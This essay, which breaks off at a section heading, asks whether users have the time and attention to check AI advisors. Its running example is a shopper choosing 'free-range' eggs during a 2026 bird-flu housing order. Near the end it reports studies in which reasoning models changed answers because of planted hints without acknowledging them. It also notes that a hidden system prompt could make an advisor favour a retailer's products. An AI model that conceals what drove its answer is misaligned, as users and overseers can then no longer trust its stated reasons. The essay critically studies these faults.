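# Whether people have the time to check the information behind AI advice

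## What is there to check when an AI gives advice?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends something or supplies information while a person makes the final decision. People ask these systems what to buy, which treatment to choose, whether they can claim a benefit, and what the right thing to do would be. The advisor may be a program built for one purpose or a general chatbot, but either way the user usually has to judge whether the advice rests on the right information. This means checking whether the information is true, relevant, complete and sensibly weighed.

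An AI system is an advisor when a person makes the final decision. When a bank's software blocks a card payment by itself, the customer learns of it afterwards. If the same software only flagged the payment to a clerk, who then blocked it or let it through, it would be an advisor. Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of human decisions made with AI, describes the human as the judge and the AI as an assistant. The distinction can be less clear in practice. For example, a shopper who approves a proposed grocery basket every week without opening the list is only formally making the decision.

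### A shopper and a box of eggs

*The Artificial Moral Advisor*, by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), describes a shopper who wants to relieve animal suffering and so looks for genuinely free-range eggs. At the shelf, she has neither the time nor the mental resources to gather and process the information she needs. The paper proposes software that would tell her which option best fits her own moral principles. Suppose she is in England in the last week of November 2026 and asks a chatbot on her phone which eggs best meet her concern for animal welfare.

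The advisor answers her question in four steps. It gathers information, selects some of it, weighs the selection and recommends a box. Giubilini and Savulescu illustrate a similar sequence with a phone app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby. The app takes in the layout of the city, turns it into a map, marks the restaurants that match the user's criteria and displays the result. The user supplies the criteria and sees the display, but most of what could go wrong happens in the steps between.

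Eggs come with a lot of information. Shops in England and Wales may sell only eggs with a code on the shell, according to the trading-standards guide Business Companion. The code starts with 0 for organic, 1 for free-range, 2 for barn or 3 for caged hens, followed by the country of origin and the production site number. The box must also show the farming method, quality grade, weight grade, best-before date and some other details. None of the required information covers where the hens were when they laid the eggs.

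In that week the hens were indoors. Keepers across England who sell eggs had to house their birds from 13 November, according to *National Housing Order declared to protect birds from Avian Influenza* (2026), a notice from Defra, the department responsible for farming. A similar order took effect in Wales on 23 November, and FarmingUK's *Bird flu strikes two more poultry farms* (2026) confirms that the orders cover free-range egg farmers.

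The egg boxes kept their free-range label when the hens were ordered indoors. Under the older rules, a producer could sell eggs as free-range for the first 16 weeks of a housing order and then had to relabel them as barn eggs. The Soil Association's *Change to free-range egg labelling requirements during mandatory housing orders for poultry* (2025) reports that new regulations in England and Wales removed the limit, so the label now stays for as long as the order lasts. The box that the shopper's phone recommends is therefore lawfully labelled "free-range", although its eggs come from hens that cannot go outside.

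### Four questions about the recommendation

She could check whether each piece of information is true. Some of it is easy to check. If the advisor says the eggs are code 1, she can open the box and read the stamp. But she cannot check for herself that the stamp is accurate. For that she depends on government inspectors, who visit farms, packing centres and shops, according to the official guidance *Egg marketing standards*. Checking a source can also mislead her. In late November 2026 the same guidance still gave 16 weeks as the limit for the free-range label, which appears to be out of date. An advisor that relied on it would misstate the law to her, and if she followed the link, she would find the same error on the government page.

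Relevance is separate from accuracy, since an answer can be accurate throughout and full of facts that have no bearing on the choice. The weight grade of an egg, for example, does not help someone worried about hens. A fact may become relevant only when combined with two or three others, as the best-before date does here. Business Companion gives 28 days from laying as the maximum, so if English eggs have a best-before date of 11 December 2026 or later, the hens laid them on or after 13 November, when the housing order was in force. The shopper would also have to find out that the eggs were English, because the stamp gives the country of origin only as "UK".

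She could also ask whether anything relevant is missing. If the advisor tells her only that the eggs are free-range, it has made no false statement, but she will probably picture hens on grass. Daniel Zeichner, the minister who brought in the English regulations, accepts that there will be concerns about consumers not getting quite what they seem to be getting, according to the official record of the committee debate, Hansard's *Draft Free-Range Egg Marketing Standards (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2024* (2025). His response was to encourage retailers to put up signs near the eggs, but this doesn't oblige them to do so, and someone who orders by phone wouldn't see the signs. Switching to organic eggs, as an advisor might suggest, wouldn't help her either. The Soil Association notes that these also keep their label during a housing order, provided that the farm meets the other organic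 requirements.

What remains to check is how the advisor weighs the facts. Even if it has reported the housing order and every statement in its answer is correct, it still has to choose which eggs to recommend. One could argue for barn eggs, because neither kind of hen is going outside at the moment. One could also argue that buying free-range supports farms that let their hens out for the rest of the year and keep paying for the free-range system while the birds are inside, as Zeichner pointed out to the committee.

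Much depends on how long the hens are kept indoors. The previous winter's housing order lasted 22 weeks, from 6 November 2025 (Business Companion, *GB-wide Avian Influenza Prevention Zone and housing order for England*, 2025) to 9 April 2026 (Simpson, *Avian flu housing rules in England and Wales lift this week*, 2026). Zeichner put a free-range hen's normal laying period at around 90 weeks and said the rule change affects only a small part of it. That is fair if one counts only the six weeks beyond the old limit, but the full 22 weeks are about a quarter of the laying period, and a hen that began to lay in October 2025 has since been kept in under a second order. Two advisors could have all these figures and still recommend different boxes of eggs, and checking the facts would not show the shopper whose advice to follow.

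### Why relevance depends on values

The shopper asked about "animal welfare", which has more than one meaning. *The Science of Animal Behavior and Welfare* describes three overlapping approaches as historical themes in the field. One is biological functioning, which researchers assess through health, production and physiology. Another is naturalness, the extent to which an animal can behave naturally. The third concerns feelings, including fear and anxiety.

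Each approach to welfare makes different facts relevant, and the fact that the hens are indoors can count as good or bad depending on the approach. A shopper who thinks of welfare mainly as health needs to know about infection. FarmingUK counted 14 confirmed outbreaks in England by 25 November, and Defra was to cull all the poultry at the two newest sites, so on this view the housing order may well be good for hens. For a shopper who values a natural life, the main fact about the eggs is that the hens have lost their open-air run. A shopper concerned with feelings needs to know how birds used to ranging cope with months in a shed, and perhaps how they cope with being let out again. Simpson passes on Defra's advice that keepers might need to release them gradually, over several days, to limit welfare problems.

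Better science can narrow such differences. According to *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, the three approaches once seemed to lead to conflicting conclusions, but scientists now widely accept that biological function and feelings belong to one integrated system. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* makes the same point and keeps natural living as a benchmark for judging the restrictions that people impose on animals. So part of the old disagreement was about facts, but measurement alone will not settle how much it matters that a hen who is healthy and calm indoors never goes out.

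Giubilini and Savulescu's account of software advisors starts from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-ethical fact and so never has to choose among them. A working advisor does have to choose, and on their account it should choose by the user's own values, so advisors serving different people would gather different facts. Nobody can then check whether the information is relevant by looking at it alone. The user has to compare it with what she cares about, which she may never have put into words. The shopper typed only two words, and the advisor had to decide what they meant, perhaps without telling her.

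### Why an omission is harder to notice

When AI advice contains a false statement, the shopper can at least read it, and it often indicates where to check. She can compare a claim about the code on the shell with the shell itself, but she has nothing to look up when the advice omits a fact. To notice that the housing order is missing from the answer, she would have to know or suspect that there was one, and if she already knew, she would have needed the advisor less. She also can't be sure when she has finished looking for omissions, because after finding one missing fact she still doesn't know whether there are others.

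Omissions also have different causes. The advisor may have drawn on older pages and never found the housing order. It may have found the order and discarded it as irrelevant, or judged it relevant but left it out of a short reply. She cannot tell which happened from the reply alone, and these causes call for different remedies.

The shopper wanted some things left out, because an answer that contained everything about eggs would leave her to sort through it herself. A gap counts as an omission only if it is relevant, which again depends on her values. Failing to mention the open-air run is a serious fault in advice to a shopper who cares about natural behaviour, and a smaller one in advice to somebody who asked only about disease.

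### Time and leisure

All this takes time, but it also takes leisure, meaning free and uninterrupted attention for deliberation. Giubilini and Savulescu mention both time and mental resources when they describe the shopper's difficulty, but they don't make much of the difference. It deserves more emphasis, because a person can have plenty of time and hardly any leisure in this sense.

A man has an hour left to submit a benefit claim online, and an AI advisor has told him which of two benefits to apply for. He is also minding a toddler, answering messages from work and waiting on hold for the helpline, so he doesn't have ten minutes to think about whether the advisor took account of his change of address, or what he would lose by choosing the other benefit. A woman with a quiet fifteen minutes on a train has more opportunity to think about such questions, even though she has less time overall.

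The four questions probably differ in how much leisure they need. Someone can test a single fact between interruptions, by looking at the shell, dealing with the child and looking again. Weighing is harder to do that way, because the person has to keep several considerations in mind at once and compare them with what they value. To suspect an omission, a person needs enough leisure to wonder what the advice left out. Someone with time but no leisure may therefore confirm a fact or two, find them correct and stop, thinking they have checked the advice. A later deadline would give the man with the benefit claim more time, but it might not give him more leisure.

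### Reliance, overreliance, automation bias and deference

Four terms describe what people do with advice, checked or not.

Relying on advice means acting on it, whether or not you say you trust it. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A shopper who complains that chatbots make things up but still buys the product a chatbot recommended has relied on its advice.

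Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The shopper over-relies if the advisor tells her that code 3 means free-range and she takes home eggs from caged hens as a result. Both terms need a standard for judging whether advice is wrong. The standard for what a code means is public, but the standard for weighing a hen's health against its freedom can only come from the shopper's values, so the same recommendation may be wrong for her and right for the next customer. People can also avoid overreliance without checking anything. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who accept all the advice from a highly accurate system may do well while merely complying with it. They reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

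Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Suppose the shop has put up one of the minister's signs. The shopper reads that the hens are kept indoors, but still goes by the advice on her phone that they range outside. Such a bias can lead to overreliance, but so can a lack of time. A shopper who hurried past without seeing the sign might buy the same box.

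Deference is adopting a judgment because the advisor made it, without being convinced by the reasons for it. The shopper defers if she believes that free-range farming is kinder than barn farming only because the chatbot said so. If the chatbot's reasons persuaded her to buy the same eggs, she would be relying on it without deferring. The judgment she defers to may still be correct.

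## Can people who lack time to decide find time to check the advisor?

The shopper asked an AI advisor about eggs because she lacked the time and mental resources to work out the answer herself. Checking the advice also takes both, so she may be no better able to check it than she was to choose the eggs unaided. The same difficulty arises for most of the decisions that Giubilini and Savulescu have in mind for their proposed software, the artificial moral advisor (AMA).

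These decisions can be small or large. A woman who cares about the environment wants to recycle an empty cup, but she doesn't know what it's made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin, so she guesses, and is often wrong by her own standard. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although those diseases cause more illness and death. In both cases, Giubilini and Savulescu see people who sincerely hold a principle but fail to apply it consistently, particularly when they have to decide quickly.

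### Choosing which facts to gather

The AMA is modeled on the ideal observer, which Firth described in 1952 as part of a theory of what moral statements mean. On this theory, calling an action right means roughly that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture and use all these facts at once, an ability Firth called omnipercipience. The shopper lacks both the information and the capacity to keep it all in mind. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise like a normal person.

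Firth gave the observer every fact, not just the morally relevant ones, because he was trying to define morality. A rule for picking out the morally relevant facts would have assumed a view of what morality is. The AMA does need such a rule, and the rule comes from the user's values, so its advice is conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to do this.

Someone therefore has to supply the values. The AMA might ask the user what she thinks is right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. Or she might choose a ready-made version, such as one that a Catholic expert has set up for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply where. The ready-made version saves effort but makes checking harder, because a user who couldn't have named the principles herself will struggle to tell whether they led the AMA to the right facts.

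Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, described an AI that would monitor, prompt and advise people according to their values. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their procedure at length. The user assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list, such as legality, fairness or environmental protection. The program scores each possible action against each value, from −1 (fully compromises) to 1 (fully upholds). It then adjusts these scores by the weights and suggests the best action.

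Suppose the shopper gives "not harming others", which for her includes hens, a weight of 1, and environmental protection a weight of 0.5. The program scores free-range eggs at 0.8 for not harming and −0.2 for the environment, and barn eggs at 0.2 for both. (These scores are invented.) If it multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, free-range eggs get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and barn eggs get 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it recommends free-range. If it also finds the housing order and lowers the free-range score for not harming from 0.8 to 0.2, the free-range total drops to 0.1 and it recommends barn eggs.

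Both calculations use the same weights, which the shopper can check in a few seconds because she chose them. The 0.8 is wrong, but she would have to know that the hens are indoors to recognise that.

### The objection from lack of time

This suggests an objection to any AMA that leaves the checking to its users:

1. People need the advisor because they cannot gather and process the information that their own principles call for.
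2. To check whether the advisor used the relevant information, they would have to gather and process much of it themselves.
3. Therefore, the people who need the advisor cannot check it.

Giubilini and Savulescu don't discuss this objection, but Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) raise a similar one in *Artificial Moral Advisors*. They compare the user's position to the problem of the criterion, which they trace to the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus. They argue that the user must already know what good moral advice is to tell it from bad, and if she knows that, she hardly needs the advisor.

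That last step goes too far. Someone who has forgotten a padlock's combination still knows what it means for the lock to open, and would be glad to be told the number. In the same way, the shopper can know what she wants for hens without knowing which box of eggs provides it. The objection from lack of time avoids this problem, because it is only that she may not have time to find out whether the eggs meet her standard, even though she knows what she is looking for.

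### When people are short of time

The first premise is true of the shopper at the shelf, but she may have more time at home. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe a similar case. Flora is at lunch with friends who have been arguing about diet, and by the time the waiter reaches her she no longer knows what she ought to order. She wonders whether fish feel pain and how the farm treated the chickens. The paper distinguishes help on the spot from help in advance. If an advisor had briefed Flora the evening before, she could have checked some of its claims and used what she learned at many later lunches.

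Checking in advance works as long as the facts don't change. If the shopper had checked her advisor's recommendation in the first week of November 2026, she would have found no housing order in force in England, but her conclusion would have been out of date by the end of the month. In an emergency, nobody has time to check the particular case in advance. Liu and colleagues think an AMA might be more realistic if developers restricted it to healthcare, where doctors already work with an agreed set of ethical principles and often have to act under pressure. But a doctor who needs ethical advice within minutes is the user with the least opportunity to check it.

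Not everyone who might use an AMA is short of time. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that people may have all the information and still misjudge it, for example because fear makes an outcome seem more probable than it is. Someone like this could have plenty of time and still need help, so the first premise doesn't describe her. But as Liu and colleagues argue, the biases that distorted her own decision can also distort how she judges the AMA's advice.

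### Checking is sometimes easier than finding

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which makes the second premise less plausible than it first seems. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but if you tell them the numbers are 89 and 97, they can confirm it with one multiplication.

Advice can be like this when it comes with its evidence. If the advisor tells the shopper that the hens are indoors and links to the official notice, she can open the notice, check the date, and see that the fact matters to her. She didn't have to search for it, and might never have thought to. So when an advisor gives its evidence, the second premise is false for much of what it reports.

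The premise is more plausible when the advisor claims that one option is the best. If a phone shows a train home at 14:10, you can confirm it with a glance at the timetable. If the phone lists the 14:10 as the quickest way home, you would have to check the other trains too, and perhaps the buses. A recommendation nearly always includes a claim of the second kind. Recommending one box of eggs implies that no other box fits the shopper's values better and that no missing fact would change the result. To confirm that, she would have to repeat much of the search.

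A shorter check might still help her, because a single relevant omission is enough to undermine a recommendation. A quick search for news about free-range hens might well turn up the housing order. If it turned up nothing, she would have learned little, since a quick search can easily miss things. Five minutes of checking can therefore sometimes expose bad advice, though it will rarely be enough to establish that a recommendation is good.

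People who need the advisor can check part of what it reports, so the objection's conclusion is too strong. They are least able to check whether it has left something out.

### Relying on a record instead of a check

Perhaps the shopper doesn't need to check each recommendation. People use kitchen scales without testing them every time they bake, and anyone in doubt can put a one-kilogram bag of sugar on them. She might reasonably rely on an advisor with a good record in the same way, even when she has no time to check a particular recommendation.

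*Questioning the Role of Moral AI as an Adviser* (Serafimova, 2021) discusses a theoretical defence of relying on technology without checking it, which comes from Nickel, a philosopher of technology. He contrasts two approaches. Under "justified trust ethics", people should have adequate reasons for important decisions, so in some contexts those who make or deploy a technology must give users evidence about it. Under "trustworthiness ethics", makers need only ensure that the technology is as reliable as possible and persuade people that it is reliable enough. One argument for the second approach is that relying on good technology makes people better off, and having a justification as well brings no further benefit.

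On that view, the shopper loses nothing by not checking, as long as the advisor is reliable. But somebody has to find out whether it is, and she can't learn much about that from her own experience. She can check a weather forecast by seeing whether it rains, but eating the eggs teaches her nothing about the hens. She could happily buy them a hundred times while the advisor left out the same information each time. Klincewicz notes that people's confidence in a machine often depends on its past performance, and that they sometimes trust automated systems when they shouldn't. A long record without complaints could make the shopper more confident without giving her a good reason to be.

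Independent testers could do better because they would have the time. They could invent shoppers with stated values, research the relevant facts, and count how often the advisor reported them. Testing whether the advisor weighs those facts properly would be harder, because the testers would need to know the right answer. The paper *AI Moral Enhancement* raises a similar objection to proposals to replace human moral judgment with an AI "oracle", arguing that they presume we already know many things we are still working out. An AMA has an easier task because it only has to follow the user's own values, but a test with other people's values may not show how well it follows hers.

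O'Neill and colleagues doubt that a user could ever adequately confirm that such a system follows her values. Designers have to choose how to present the options, for example, and the order of a list can affect how people reason about it. The user will not know about many of these choices and cannot inspect them. Giubilini and Savulescu present IBM's Watson, which was meant to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, as software that already processes information in the way an AMA would. According to Liu and colleagues, IBM shelved the project in 2020. Some of its recommendations for cancer treatment were unsafe and incorrect, and it could not take account of what individual patients valued because it aimed only at maximising disease-free survival. A patient given a single recommendation would probably have had little chance of discovering either fault.

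Serafimova concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. She cites an engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system will perform a required function under given conditions for a stated time. Trust between people involves more. Someone you trust may act out of goodwill or because she knows you depend on her, and you can blame her if she lets you down. You may be angry or frustrated when an AI system fails, but Serafimova argues that you cannot blame it and therefore cannot trust it.

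Serafimova doesn't apply this distinction to checking, but it affects how much the shopper needs to check. Suppose a friend who keeps hens knows what the shopper cares about. The shopper can expect her friend to mention that the hens are indoors, because her friend wants her to choose well. This expectation partly replaces checking. If Serafimova is right, the shopper can't expect goodwill from an AI advisor and has to go by evidence of how well it performs.

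### Would bad advice make the user stop and think?

Giubilini and Savulescu make two points that could answer the objection, although they offer them in response to other worries. One concerns advice that the user finds wrong or too demanding. Suppose a man tells his AMA that he wants to do as much good as possible, and it often advises him to give most of his income to charity. He might decide that he has a duty to give more than he thought, and settle on a third of his income. Or he might decide to reject such a demanding morality. Either way, the advice has made him compare his principles with his judgments about particular cases and adjust one or the other, which philosophers call seeking reflective equilibrium.

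Bad advice does not usually look odd, so reflecting only when advice looks odd is little help with checking. The recommendation to buy free-range eggs looks sensible to someone who cares about animal welfare, so the shopper has no reason to stop and think. If the advisor had found the housing order and recommended barn eggs without saying why, she would probably have thought it had made a mistake and stopped to reflect, even though that advice would have been better informed.

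Liu and colleagues doubt that even surprising advice would force anyone to reflect, because the user can ignore it or ask somebody else. They cite research on motivated cognition, the tendency to accept information that suits one's outlook and attack information that doesn't, and report that studies found the same pattern in people's willingness to act on AI recommendations. They also worry that an AMA that learned from its user's reactions might recommend more of what she already likes. Giubilini and Savulescu themselves suggest that an AMA could remember how a user has adjusted her principles, so that later advice would be closer to her considered judgments. They see this as an improvement, and it may be one, but it would also leave her with fewer surprises to reflect on.

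The other point comes from Giubilini and Savulescu's discussion of the "bootstrapping problem". If someone takes a drug to make herself more empathetic, she has to judge the result with the mind the drug has changed. An AMA is a separate device, so she can assess it without examining her own dispositions. This is an advantage, but they admit that it doesn't solve the problem, because the user instructs the AMA with her own moral criteria and then uses the same criteria to assess its advice.

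This circularity does little harm in the egg case. The shopper wants hens to go outside, and she would reconsider the recommendation as soon as she learned that they can't. She is missing a fact, and she doesn't get it merely because the advisor is separate from her. The circularity matters more when the user's values are at fault.

Klincewicz imagines a white American called John who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it, because his upbringing left him biased against Chinese people. If the bias is unconscious, advice might help. If John knows about the bias and endorses it, Klincewicz expects him to explain the advice away, even if he has given justice and benevolence the maximum weight. Giubilini and Savulescu would add basic moral filters to an AMA to exclude unacceptable criteria, but these might well miss John's bias, since the values he has entered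 are respectable.

In Serafimova's extension of the case, John may value both justice and legality, and may even double-check his decision not to intervene. But he assumes that whatever the police do is legal and that whatever is legal is just, so his check confirms the decision. She concludes that reliable computation is not enough to change discriminatory attitudes, and she makes a similar argument about racism in the abstract of *How to Assign Weights to Values?* (Serafimova 2020). She also argues, less convincingly, that Savulescu and Maslen's rules allow John to give only one value the highest weight, which he cannot do. The passage that Klincewicz quotes contains no such restriction, and in Klincewicz's version of the case John gives two values the highest weight.

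Neither Serafimova's 2021 paper nor the abstract of the earlier one addresses whether users have time to check an advisor. The closest she comes is reporting Nickel's concern that most people may be unable to give adequate reasons for their trust because they aren't experts. That concern is about expertise, which people may lack even if they have plenty of time. John has already checked his decision once, and more time would make no difference unless he spent it questioning his view of Chinese people.

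## Can users see what the advisor considered?

Checking is easier when an advisor supplies its evidence, but how much a user can inspect depends on how the advisor works. Some advisors apply written rules, and others calculate a score from past cases. The chatbot on the shopper's phone is a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue a piece of writing. It can also search the web for documents before it answers.

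### Rules and scores

A rule-based advisor applies conditions that somebody has written down. Suppose a website tells the man with the toddler to claim a housing benefit if he pays rent and has savings below £10,000 (an invented rule). If the website publishes the rule, he can apply it himself and should get the same answer. He can also see that his change of address isn't one of the conditions and so didn't affect the advice, though he may still not know whether it should have.

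A statistical scoring model takes more effort to follow. Its developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a computer works out how much weight to give each fact to predict those outcomes. A model that predicts whether a claim will succeed might add two points for each child and subtract three for an earlier refusal. If the list is short and the developers publish the weights, the man can recalculate his own score. But he can't tell from the weights why an earlier refusal counts against him. People who have been refused before may tend not to qualify, or officials may be harder on them. If the model combines hundreds of facts in complicated ways, he is unlikely to be able to follow the calculation, and the website may show him only the final score.

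Rules and scoring models work from a fixed list of facts, so a user who has the list knows what the advisor could not have considered. A language model that searches has no such list, because it works from whatever it finds for that question and whatever it learned in training.

### From the question to the answer

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the searches. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each of the four companies. Using their results, we can follow the shopper's question through the process and see where the housing order could be left out.

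The model first decides whether to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the 1,000 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. If the shopper's advisor doesn't search, it answers from its training, which probably ended before the housing order began.

If the advisor does search, it writes its own query. Nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 terms, but almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The shopper's question might become "best free-range eggs animal welfare UK", which is sensible but leaves out whether anything has changed this month. The models often sent several queries, typically two per prompt on Claude and four on Grok, and used the early results to make later queries more specific. A passing mention of bird flu in the first results could lead the advisor to the housing order. If those results don't mention bird flu, the later queries may only narrow down the choice of brand.

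A search engine then returns candidate pages, on average about 5 per query on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT. Each platform's engine favoured certain sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok, but Claude's search returned neither. Two shoppers who ask different chatbots the same question could therefore get advice based on different sites without realising it.

Ranking puts the candidates in order and removes some of them. The logs don't show the platforms' ranking algorithms, but Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, publish the formula for their own system. It cuts documents into 500-character passages and scores each one as 0.6 times its similarity in meaning to the query plus 0.4 times a keyword score. When it searches files the user supplied, it drops any passage that scores below 0.45. Suppose a passage about the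 housing order scores 0.6 for meaning but only 0.1 for keywords, because it uses the phrase "captive birds" and doesn't contain the words "eggs" or "welfare". Its total is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40, so the system discards it.

The system then gives the model the remaining passages along with the question. Systems often shorten sources at this point, which can remove a qualification that appears further down the page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested the effect of this shortening on a small model meant for personal devices. When the model received more of each retrieved source, the share of its cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. But it still cited only about 40% of the evidence it should have cited, because the search had not found the rest.

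When the model then writes the answer, it may leave out something in the text it was given or add something from its training. Amani and colleagues split answers into separate claims, looked for support in the pages the search had returned, and found none for at least 15 to 20% of the claims. On ChatGPT, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that their attached citation supported.

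Finally, the answer cites only some of its sources. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per prompt, and its answers cited about four. Across the platforms, answers cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the returned pages. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims had their support in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

The donated logs contain the queries and the returned pages, so a determined user might be able to recover them later. She would still not see the model's internal processing or why one page ranked above another.

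### Instructions and training data

The company that runs a chatbot usually gives the model instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation. Amani and colleagues tested how these instructions affect searching, using three OpenAI models whose system prompts other people had worked out and published. The model o4-mini searched for 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions, and for 478 with the instructions for GPT-5.3-chat. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.3-chat never searched for more than 169 prompts under any of the instructions. Still, text that users never see determined whether o4-mini looked anything up for many questions. A supermarket that ran the shopper's advisor could also instruct it to put the shop's own eggs first, and she couldn't tell from the reply.

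Training data are even harder to inspect. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of AI-generated information for patients, reports that biases and mistakes in the source material carry over into the answers, and that models often gave no references unless users asked for them. Patients cannot trace these mistakes to their origin because the model has blended the original text with everything else it learned.

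Researchers who test these systems have much the same difficulty. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* tested ChatGPT with 61 questions in August 2026 without turning on any search function. The researchers could not tell whether it had searched anyway, and they had no information about how OpenAI had developed the version they used. A patient who has one question and ten minutes to check the answer is unlikely to find out more.

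### Do cited sources support the claims?

A citation at least gives the user a source to open. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The official egg guidance exists and supports the claim that the free-range label lasts 16 weeks, but it is inadequate because it is out of date.

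Invented sources have become less of a problem. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an early test of five models in which four made up many of their web addresses. The fifth, which searched the web first, did not. In later data from Amani and colleagues, only 1 to 2% of cited addresses were invented.

AI models often cite real sources that don't support their claims. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with SourceCheckup, a program that generates medical questions like those people ask on health forums, splits each answer into statements and compares each statement with its cited sources. The test covered 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for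 GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half the answers contained at least one such statement. Doctors' independent assessments supported the results.

Someone who has time to check only one statement in a GPT-4o answer, picked at random, has about a 70% chance of finding that the source supports it. But the chance that the whole answer is supported is only a little over 50%, so one successful check is weaker evidence about the rest than she might assume.

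Systems newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which search for longer and write a report with citations. Its tests included GPT-5, Perplexity and Gemini, and citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the three top-ranked open-source deep-research systems on 20 questions. For Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation. The share was 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Sentences with no citation counted as failures, which makes this test stricter than checking only the citations that appear, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o.

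The study also traced where mistakes began. In these systems, several models work in turn. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. Summaries of a single document were mostly accurate. In MS-Agent's, 0.9% of the sampled sentences contained mistakes, compared with 62% in AI-Q's summaries of several documents at once. A claim that one model invented could also pass through the later models unchanged and appear in the report with a citation.

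About 31% of the faulty sentences in AI-Q's reports made claims that went beyond the information the responsible model had received. In the rest, the information had some basis in what the model received, but the report gave no source, gave an incomplete set of sources, or relied on notes that had no citation themselves. A reader who opens a link and finds no support cannot easily tell whether the claim is false or is true but comes from a page she has never seen. Some of these faults look fixable. In a test on 50 questions, telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported sentences by about five percentage points.

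None of these measurements shows how often a source that supports a claim is also adequate for the person asking. The researchers could compare a statement with a web page, but to judge adequacy they would have needed to know what the user wanted to do and what she cared about.

### Does the stated reasoning name what changed the answer?

Some chatbots also display written reasoning before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other, and the text may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

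Researchers test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint changed its answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed a particular option was correct, and another was that the model itself had chosen that option in an earlier conversation.

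The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the hint was acknowledged in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and bigger models did not reliably have higher rates. The rate was 79.4% for hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for hints about the model's own earlier answer.

Young built on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, and reports that they found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Possible reasons for the difference include more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. None of these percentages should be taken as a general rate at which models disclose their reasons, because the results differ so much for what is nominally the same model.

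The definition of acknowledgement also made a large difference within Young's own data. One method, which began by looking for telltale words such as "professor", counted 97.3% of the answers changed by the professor hint as acknowledged. Another used an AI judge to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and counted 53.9%. The reasoning seems to have often mentioned the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. A user could read such reasoning carefully and still not realise that the hint had changed the answer.

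A user may not see the reasoning, or may have time to read only the answer. Young used a rough keyword count and found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the count found one in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, and warns that searching for mentions of the hint can mislead, because a model may mention one that had no influence on it. This is a reasonable objection to using the test to judge the whole chain of thought. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know what changed the advice, since an accurate account can still leave out the deciding factor. A more serious limit is that Young's study used exam questions with planted hints, rather than requests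 from people for advice about their own lives.

### What a list of considerations leaves open

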